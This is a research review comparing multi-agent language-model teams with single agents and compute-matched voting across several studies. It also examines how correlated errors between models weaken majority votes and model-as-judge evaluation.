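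$$p_A - p_G = (p_A - f) + (f - p_G).$$

The term $f - p_G$ is the gain from extra compute, and $p_A - f$ is the gain or loss from coordination. In debates that Choi, Zhu and Li ran in 2025, teams beat a single answer by 4.5 percentage points on average, but a vote over the agents' first answers beat it by 7.6 points. Debating therefore reduced the teams' gain by about 3 points.

Nobody can measure $f$ exactly, because there may always be a better way to use the budget without communication. Any actual vote gives only a lower limit on $f$. This makes it easier to rule out a benefit from coordination than to establish one. If a vote uses no more resources than the team and scores at least as well, coordination gave no advantage. Evidence that coordination helped requires the team to outscore a method without communication that has at least as many resources, and even then another such method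 might have scored higher.

### How many samples does a debate cost?

Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and each agent reads the others' answers from the previous round before writing its next one. Measured in tokens, the debate costs as much as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent samples. The term $KT$ counts the calls, since each agent reads the question and writes an answer in every round. In each of the $T-1$ rounds after the first, $K$ agents also read $K-1$ answers apiece. The number $r$ is the share of a sample's tokens that belong to the answer rather than the question, so reading one more answer costs $r$ of a sample.

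Take three agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$. The debate costs

$$k = 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 9$$

samples, so a fair rival is a vote over nine answers. Five agents debating for three rounds cost as much as 35 samples. If every prompt also repeats all the answers from all earlier rounds, the figure rises to 52.5. A researcher who compares the 35-sample debate with a vote over five answers, one per agent, gives the vote only a seventh of the tokens.

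### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this accounting to 516 team configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies compared their teams with both a greedy answer and repeated samples, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The teams beat the greedy answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when they were compared with repeated samples.

Only 15 of the 53 wins that disappeared had been clearly larger than statistical noise to begin with. Many of the others may never have been real improvements, so it would be wrong to attribute all 53 to extra sampling. But wins that were only noise are not evidence that coordination helps either.

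Multi-agent teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than baselines given repeated samples or a matched budget, and did not beat them in 74% of comparisons. The average deficit was 5.1 points against repeated samples and 1.2 points where the studies matched a resource. Of the 516 configurations, 356 did no better than a baseline that used the same amount of the resource or less. Another 51 beat a baseline that used at least as much as they did. The remaining 109 are undetermined because the team beat only baselines that used less compute or whose resource use the study did not report.

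The audit is not a random sample of the field. Six of the nine studies are sceptical re-tests of earlier claims, and one study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Some agent teams also did so badly that a technical failure is the most likely explanation. One framework scored between 5% and 25% on six benchmarks where the same small model alone scored between 40% and 86%. Excluding that framework's small-model results reduces the average deficit only from 4.2 to 3.6 points, so broken software does not explain most of the deficit.

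Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran his own experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, debated 250 questions for three rounds. They answered 56.7% correctly and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent samples from the same model got 58.1% right with 13,982 tokens per question. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate. Debate could therefore be slightly better than voting on this test, but a large advantage is unlikely.

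He also tested a "mixture of agents", in which several copies of the model answer separately and another call combines their answers. It scored 7.2 points lower than voting given the same resources, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

In another version of the debate, he replaced every message from another agent with text of the same length about a different question. Accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 55.0%, which suggests that the agents had not been learning much from each other's arguments. However, a model this small may be bad at using good arguments, so the result may not hold for the much stronger models in current research systems.

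### When every agent has the same evidence

The agents in the MMLU-Pro debate all read the same question and had no other source of evidence. There is a mathematical reason to expect little from their conversation. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X$ the evidence that all the agents share, $X_1, \ldots, X_K$ the evidence that only one agent has, and $H$ the transcript of their discussion. The conditional mutual information $I(Y; H \mid X)$ measures how much an ideal reasoner who already knows $X$ would learn about $Y$ by reading $H$. The theorem is that

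$$I(Y; X_1, \ldots, X_K \mid X) = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad I(Y; H \mid X) = 0.$$

If the agents' private evidence adds no information about the correct answer beyond the evidence they share, their discussion adds none either. Each message depends only on the agent's evidence, the earlier messages and random choices in sampling. Those random choices are unrelated to the correct answer, so the message cannot add information about it.

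Suppose five agents read the same paper, which reports that a drug slowed a disease in mice. However long they discuss it, they won't find out whether another laboratory failed to repeat the experiment. But if one agent has also read about a failed replication, it can tell the others.

Sometimes private evidence is useful only in combination. Suppose three agents each receive a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. Knowing any two of the numbers is no better than guessing, so the agents need all three to find the answer.

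The theorem concerns an ideal reasoner, who has already drawn every conclusion the evidence supports, so it does not prove that debate is useless, or even that voting is better for the same computation. The question "What is 37 × 43?" contains all the information needed to work out 1,591, but a language model may still need several lines of arithmetic. A second agent that notices a slip adds no information in the technical sense, yet it improves the answer. Discussion is one way to use extra computation, and only testing can show whether it works better than voting or longer thought. The theorem also does not apply when an agent uses a tool, because a web search or an experiment brings in new evidence.

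Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three situations in which communication could still raise accuracy: the agents have different evidence, an external check filters their revisions, or the agents run on models that make different errors. None of the audit's pooled comparisons tested a mixed-model team against a vote over the same models, so the audit provides very little evidence about whether mixing models helps.

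### Google and MIT's 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT tested teams on tasks that need many steps and tools. They compared a single agent with the independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid team layouts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Every layout had the same instructions and tools. The single agent could take more steps than any one team member, to make up for working alone.

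The last column of the table is the range across the team layouts, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answer questions as a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information across many web pages | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| WorkBench | Carry out common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
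| Terminal-Bench | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| PlanCraft | Plan how to craft items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

On Finance Agent, the centralised layout did best, raising the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, independent teams did worst, succeeding only 17.0% of the time. The average effect of using a team across all six benchmarks was −0.3%, but some individual effects were large enough to determine whether a system succeeded or failed.

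The agents' transcripts suggest why the two extremes differ so much. A financial question about a merger splits easily into parts. One agent can research regulation and the news, another can read company filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. A single agent has to work through the same material in sequence and tends to cover it in less depth. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The team used up its budget on messages between agents, while the single agent used that budget on the task.

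Software engineering seems more like PlanCraft than like financial analysis. *CooperBench* (2026) describes a "curse of coordination", in which cooperating coding agents do much worse than one agent with the same total workload.

### The 45% threshold

The result Kim and colleagues consider most robust is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. In their statistical model, adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. We might expect something like this because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time leaves a team at most ten percentage points to gain, and the team must still use resources to coordinate.

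The 45% threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each success rate comes from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points. An unlucky run can push a single agent's score below 45% and also make the team look better by comparison, so chance alone could produce part of the pattern. WorkBench is a partial exception to the threshold, since the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and decentralised teams still did slightly better.

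Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for a change at 45% in results from four studies, including this one, and found no sign of it overall. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. That seems right, since a developer whose agent already succeeds most of the time has good reason to try improving it before adding others.

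### What the error figures mean

Kim and colleagues reported "trace-level error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, with a single agent set at 1. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the transcripts, how much extra work arose when coordination failed. Final error rates differed much less, with independent teams failing on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2.

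The usual explanation for the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 is that a coordinator catches mistakes before they reach the final answer, which is plausible because the independent teams had no such check. The figures are good evidence that unchecked work needs some form of review, but not that amplified errors are the main reason teams fail. Error amplification by itself did not significantly predict performance once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination ($p = 0.658$), although it did matter in combination with the single agent's success rate.

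The full statistical model fits modestly. Its cross-validated $R^2$ is 0.373, so it accounts for roughly 37% of the variation in success among configurations that the researchers held out when fitting it. A much simpler model, using only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little to predictions of success.

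The full model picked the best layout for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based on capability alone. But these configurations came from the same six benchmarks. Predicting success rates on a benchmark that was not used to fit the model was much harder, and a research project would be a new kind of task.

### Equal thinking budgets

The disadvantages of coordination are easier to study on tasks without tools. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a film based on an author's first novel. Single agents and teams had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning before it answers. In a sequential team, a planner divides the question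 into steps, workers take one step each, and a final model call combines the results. In a debate team, two agents answer and criticise each other before a final call decides the answer.

The table shows the average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
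| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams lead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either system to reason properly. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent has the highest average, but debate comes close with larger budgets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate scores higher at every budget, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. A cautious reading is that debate has no general advantage on these questions and loses little accuracy when the budget is large.

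Tran and Kiela support the result with an argument much like the one about shared evidence. The messages that a team passes along cannot contain more information about the answer than the full context a single agent would see. The argument assumes that the single agent can make full use of that context. To test this, they replaced a share of the words in one model's context with random ones. The single agent still did better with 30% of the words replaced, but the sequential team was clearly ahead at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. Splitting the work into steps therefore seems to help when the evidence is badly corrupted, but not when it is merely longer.

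The single agent and the sequential team often answered different questions correctly. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, both were right on 265 questions, only the single agent on 124, and only the team on 72. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to the right answer and sometimes away from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team's reasoning included the correct answer but its final answer did not. Better methods of combining results might recover some of these answers.

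### A result in favour of teams

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found that teams do better than voting for the same estimated running time. The study tested 34 configurations of voting, self-criticism, debate and mixture of agents. Its main test used 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from the same family as the one in the PACE experiment.

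A single answer was correct 64.3% of the time. Using up to about 20 times the resources of a single answer, the best voting setup reached 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture of agents 71.4%. Voting stopped improving at around ten samples, while the mixture of agents kept improving up to the largest size tested. A single model that repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer did worse than it did without revision.

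Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so debate's 1.3-point lead over voting could easily be due to chance, as could the mixture of agents' 2.7-point lead. The researchers also picked the best configurations using the same questions they report scores on, which may have favoured the team methods because they had more settings to vary. However, similar patterns appeared on a second benchmark and with the smaller Llama model. The result casts doubt on any general claim that voting beats teams, but it does not show that teams beat voting.

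### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they matched different resources. Tran and Kiela matched the limit on thinking tokens, and Wunderlich and colleagues compared systems with similar running times. Kim and colleagues describe their matching in two ways, as an equal limit on steps and as an equal budget of reasoning tokens. Even so, their centralised team took about 28 turns per task and their single agent about seven. If the token budgets were equal, the team's turns had to be much shorter.

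The choice between measuring tokens and measuring running time matters most for teams that read a lot, because a language model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. By the formulas that Wunderlich and colleagues used for their hardware, reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one. Their best debate had four agents and two rounds. If the question and each answer are equally long, this debate uses as many tokens as a vote over 14 samples, but only about as much time as a vote over nine. Teams therefore look more efficient when compared by running time than by tokens. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because voting had already levelled off by ten samples, and a vote over 14 might have done no better.

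The studies also used different baselines. Kim and colleagues ran their single agent once per task, with more steps, and did not test voting over several complete attempts. Several single agents with a good way of choosing the best result might have closed some of the gap on Finance Agent. Wunderlich and colleagues included voting but used models that were not trained to think at length before answering, and they acknowledge that reasoning models might behave differently. Reasoning models can already explore alternatives and check their work in a single context, so Tran and Kiela's comparison is probably closer to the choice developers face today.

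The largest differences are between types of task. In Kim and colleagues' study, which held the resource matching and the baseline constant, the effect of a centralised team ranged from +80.8% on Finance Agent to −50.3% on PlanCraft. On short questions, changing how resources are counted has a much smaller effect. Before arguing over tokens, it makes sense to ask whether the work divides into parts that agents can do without constantly consulting each other.

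### Anthropic's research system

The best-known result in favour of teams concerns work of that sort. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the research system described earlier, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. The single agent used the stronger of the two models, so the team did not win by having a better one.

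In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. If the evaluation was typical, the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent it beat. Anthropic did not report a comparison with equal tokens. By PACE's standard, the 90.2% is a gain over a system that used fewer tokens, and nobody can tell how much of it came from coordination.

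One suitable comparison would be a single agent that keeps notes outside its context and continues until it has used as many tokens as the team. Another would be four agents that research the question separately, followed by one call that merges their reports. If either scored close to the team, the lead agent's planning would be adding little. Planning might well help, though, because separate agents tend to repeat each other's searches. This happened in early versions of Anthropic's system even with a lead agent. When it gave vague instructions to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

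For many users, elapsed time may be a better thing to match than token count. Running subagents and searches in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. Someone who needs a report within the hour may be happy to pay for four times the tokens. None of the nine studies in the PACE audit controlled for elapsed time, so their negative results do not apply to a user in a hurry.

Anthropic advises against multi-agent systems for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and gives most coding as an example. This advice agrees with Kim and colleagues' results on software tasks.

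### From benchmarks to research projects

Most of this evidence comes from tasks far shorter than a research project. In the PACE audit, only 62 of the 474 comparisons with a sampled or matched baseline involved software engineering or web browsing. Kim and colleagues' agents used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, while the nine agents in Anthropic's April alignment study worked for a combined 800 hours.

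The theoretical case for a single agent is weaker on long research projects. The argument that messages between agents cannot contain more information than the full context assumes that one agent can hold the full context. After hundreds of experiments it no longer can, and it has to rely on its own summaries, which lose information just as messages do. Agents that run different experiments also have different evidence, so the theorem about shared evidence does not apply, and one agent can learn from another that an idea failed. Short exam questions do not test this benefit, because every agent starts with the same text.

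Wong and Buehler (2026), in *When do AI teams actually beat solo AI at science?*, studied four scientific tasks in which the evidence comes from different fields. Coordination improved accuracy when each field's evidence captured only part of the phenomenon, as in detecting the emergence of a disease or checking possible planets around other stars. When one source of evidence dominated, the team mainly made the reasoning easier to follow. But the study compared the teams with approaches that used a single source, so part of the benefit may come from having more evidence. A single agent that reads every source would be a stronger baseline.

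Research also contains long sequential stretches. In the arithmetic example, one agent can survey the literature while others test different orderings of the problems, which resembles the financial questions. Diagnosing a strange result from one training run is more like PlanCraft, because each test depends on the outcome of the last. Dividing the whole project among agents may therefore help with the survey and experiments but hurt the diagnosis. It would make more sense to divide only the survey and experiments, and leave the diagnosis to one agent with the full history.

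Teams compare better with single models in the few matched comparisons on longer, scored problems than they do on exam questions. These comparisons include the shared-forum teams of Wang and colleagues and the team that sped up programs in *Evolving Agent Teams*, though AutoScientists matched only the experiments, not the thinking. Software can quickly reject a bad idea in these tasks, which is one of the conditions under which communication should help. The comparisons give no direct evidence about research whose results nobody can score.

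A direct test would give the same long research problem and budget to a single agent with external notes, separate agents whose results are merged, and a team with a shared forum. Each arrangement would need several runs, because with only one run per arrangement, the August study could not show whether its forum helped. At the April study's price of about $18,000 a run, five runs of each would cost around $270,000.

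## Why do similar models make the same mistakes?

Suppose three agents answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 89.6\%.$$

All three are wrong on only $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of questions. When they agree, they are right 98.5% of the time.

Now suppose that 10% of the questions mislead every agent, perhaps because a common misconception points to the wrong answer. To keep each agent's accuracy at 80%, let the agents be right on eight-ninths of the other questions, with independent errors. The majority is then right 86.9% of the time, less than three points below the earlier figure. But all three agents are wrong on

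$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 10.1\%$$

of questions, over twelve times as many as before. A unanimous answer is now right only about 86% of the time. Someone who checks the team's accuracy would hardly notice the difference, while someone who treats agreement as a sign of truth would be wrong far more often than expected.

Adding agents doesn't solve the problem. Nine independent agents would reach 98.0% accuracy, but with the misleading questions they reach 89.9%, and no number of agents can get past 90%. Unanimous answers also become less reliable as agents are added. Nine agents seldom all get an ordinary question right, but they always agree on the wrong answer to a misleading one, so their unanimous answers are right only 76% of the time.

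The example treats answers as simply right or wrong. If several wrong answers are possible, agents can all be wrong and still disagree, and their disagreement would at least be a warning of an error.

### The effective number of votes

The correlation $\rho$ between two agents' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents err on exactly the same questions. If $n$ scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

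$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

A smaller number of independent scores would have an average with the same variance. That number is the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

In the example with misleading questions, $\rho$ is 0.44, and the three agents count as 1.6 independent agents. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.44 count as $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.44)$, or about two, independent judges. Adding more judges at the same average correlation can't raise this number above $1/0.44$, or about 2.3.

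The formula assumes that all the agents' errors have the same variance and that every pair of errors has roughly the same correlation. It describes the spread of an average, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

Two panels can have the same average correlation but differ in how often all their members fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 hard questions, and all 15 were wrong on six of them (3%). A standard statistical model, fitted to the average correlation between pairs, predicted a far lower rate. The mismatch remained when the panel was limited to one model from each developer. Its size is uncertain because it rests on only six questions, but the result suggests that the effective number of votes can make a panel look safer than it is.

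### Measuring shared errors

The correlation of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven developers chose the better of two chatbot replies. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The majority vote was correct on 92.7% of items, but the best single judge was correct on 95.5%.

Kohli's main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as its best member, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would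 be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these errors may come from how the models use the word "contradiction" rather than from misunderstanding the sentences. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were calling something a contradiction when most people did not, so the models may share a broader idea of what counts as one. Kohli also estimates that panels of people have about twice as many effective votes as the models. That comparison favours people, because the answer most of them choose is treated as correct, so they can't all make the same mistake.

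Models can also give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, using published results from two leaderboards whose models date mostly from 2023 and 2024.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
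| Expected if each picks a wrong answer at random | 33% | 13% |

The random baseline is quite low because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. A good exam question often includes the answer a student would get by making a common mistake, so two students who have never met may both choose it. The gap between 60% and 33% therefore reflects both the similarity between the models and the design of the questions.

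Kim, Garg and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while a pair in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. Also on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers know of no publicly stated link between the two models, but such close agreement is hard to explain by chance.

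Models' errors are also correlated when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error is its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, though Spiro gives 1.3.

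This correlation reflects both unpredictable outcomes and shared misjudgement. If two perfect forecasters each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, both will have an error of −0.5 if it lands heads and +0.5 if it lands tails. Their errors correlate perfectly although neither has made a mistake. But the models also shared a bias, as all three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus community had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so much of the models' error was avoidable.

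Estimates of unknown quantities allow a closer look, because errors have a size and a direction. A Fermi problem asks for a rough estimate, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such problems from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1. For answer $k$ to question $j$, they split the error into three parts:

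$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $c_j$ is the additional error that all its answers to question $j$ share, and $u_{jk}$ is the random variation of a single answer. Averaging reduces only $u_{jk}$. For the median model, $c_j$ accounted for 91% of the variance, so thirty answers carried about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers had varied as much but had not shared an error on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%.

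Different models also tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Even with this trend removed, two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish the correlation between models in the same family from the correlation between models in different families.

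### When one model marks another

These correlations matter to a research team because one agent often judges another's work. If the judge makes the same mistake as the author, it will mark a wrong answer as right. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a judge relying on its own answers overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own developer. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

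Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour models whose errors resemble their own. Simply counting how often two models agree would not measure this well, because two very accurate models agree on most questions anyway. The researchers' measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

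Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 0.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.813. If they agree on 90%, then $\kappa_p = (0.900 - 0.813)/(1 - 0.813)$, or about 0.46. A value of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

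Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

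So a judge from another company can still be biased if it makes similar mistakes. For example, the OpenAI models that confirmed Co-Scientist's ranking may share some of Gemini's preferences.

### Questions, training text, weights and answer keys

Several different causes can produce the same correlation.

Some questions are hard or misleading for almost anyone. For example, a blurred photograph of a cat that looks like a dog would lead people with nothing else in common to make the same mistake. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) compared the models' errors with those of people who had labelled images, judged emotions from short clips or forecast world events. Three people were all wrong about images 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and 2.7 times as often for emotions and forecasts.

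Shared training text could cause some questions to mislead models in particular. Developers all use large parts of the public web, so a mistake that is common there may end up in every model. Spiro found some sign of this by comparing human and model biases across five topics. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, both human forecasters and models overestimated "yes" most for technology, and their biases had a correlation of 0.87 across topics. But this is weak evidence that the models inherited human biases, because there were so few topics and the correlation was −0.28 for questions that closed after the release.

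Two agents that run on the same model share weights, the numbers set during training. In the Fermi study, the correlation between single answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Closely related models also make nearly the same mistakes. On Helm, a Llama model that reads both text and images gave the same answer as its text-only relative on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

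Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may make models from different developers more alike. Developers often aim for similar behaviour and sometimes train one model on another's outputs (distillation). Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with capability more strongly among models trained to follow instructions. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that traced shared behaviour across model families to training text, distillation and alignment training together. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train several models that differ in only one of them, and none of the measurement studies described here did this.

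Finally, the answer key may be wrong. If 3% of a test's listed answers are wrong, two models that answer every question correctly will both be marked wrong on those questions, and their recorded errors will correlate perfectly. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong listed answer. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so a faulty key explains little of their result. Wrong listed answers could matter more for the best models, since they account for a larger share of those models' few recorded errors.

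### How much belongs to the question?

Beaumaster and Schrater come closest to separating the effect of the question from the effect of the model. They gave five models the opening rounds of 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two conventions for using hints, and the models had to infer which. They then treated three separate answers from the same model as three observers of a player.

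The researchers estimated how often all three observers would be wrong if the only thing they shared was the difficulty of reading each player. The fourth column of the table gives this estimate, which follows from the observed rate and the reported ratio between the observed and estimated rates.

| Model | One observer wrong | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, from shared difficulty | All three wrong, observed |
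|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37% | 5.0% | 19% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 3.4% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 2.2% | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21% | 1.0% | 10% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21% | 0.9% | 10% | 16% |

For the two least accurate models, difficulty accounts for all the shared errors. Copies of Opus 5.5 are all wrong together about 15 percentage points more often than independent observers would be. Roughly nine of those points come from difficulty and six from something specific to the model.

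"Difficulty" here means that the tested models tended to get a player wrong, whatever the reason. A quarter of the players had received no hint, so the models had no evidence about them, and most answers about them named whichever convention the prompt listed first. The calculation counts that shared habit as difficulty. Four of the five models are from Anthropic, so anything Claude models have in common may also count as difficulty. The figures therefore separate errors particular to one model from errors that several share, but we can't tell from them whether a question would mislead a model trained on entirely different text.

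The same distinction helps to explain why Kohli found that difficulty played such a small role. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, but the items that confuse models are evidently not always the ones people disagree about. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer grouping of items. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges had only 2.7 effective votes.

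Another way to split shared error is into the part that inaccurate models would have anyway and the part due to correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied "false agreement", in which two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the rate of false agreement is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

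The first term is the overlap expected if the models' errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The second term includes any overlap caused by difficult questions, so this split does not separate the effect of question difficulty from the effect of similarity between the models.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, from GPT-J (2021) to recent Gemma and Qwen models. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. In the models' own yes-or-no answers, false agreement occurred on 30.2% of false claims, partly because the models answered "yes" far more often than the probes did. When the researchers adjusted each model's threshold so that it accepted as many claims as one kind of probe, the rate was 13.3%, with 9.3 points from the first term and 4.0 from the second. For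 that kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). For another kind of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families.

Lowering the correlation between two models' errors may only slightly reduce how often both accept the same false claim. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept $0.04 + 0.36 \times 0.16$, or 9.8%, of them. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

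The studies disagree somewhat about how much model family matters. Kim, Garg and colleagues found clear effects of developer and architecture. In Kohli's main test, the correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no distinguishable effect. These results suggest that the correlation is already substantial between models from different developers, and that sharing a developer adds a little to it. Whether mixing models is worthwhile also depends on their accuracy.

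### Do better models share more mistakes?

More accurate models usually have more correlated errors. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, even though CAPA adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Most of those models date from 2024, but the Hanabi results show the same relationship in models from 2026. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found it on their leaderboards.

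The correlation between agents' errors can rise without the agents sharing more mistakes. In the example at the start of this section, suppose better training reduces the error rate on ordinary questions from one in nine to one in ninety, while results on the misleading 10% stay the same. Each agent's error rate falls from 20% to 11%, and the correlation rises from 0.44 to 0.90 because the agents make fewer separate mistakes. All three agents are still wrong together on about 10% of questions, almost the same as before.

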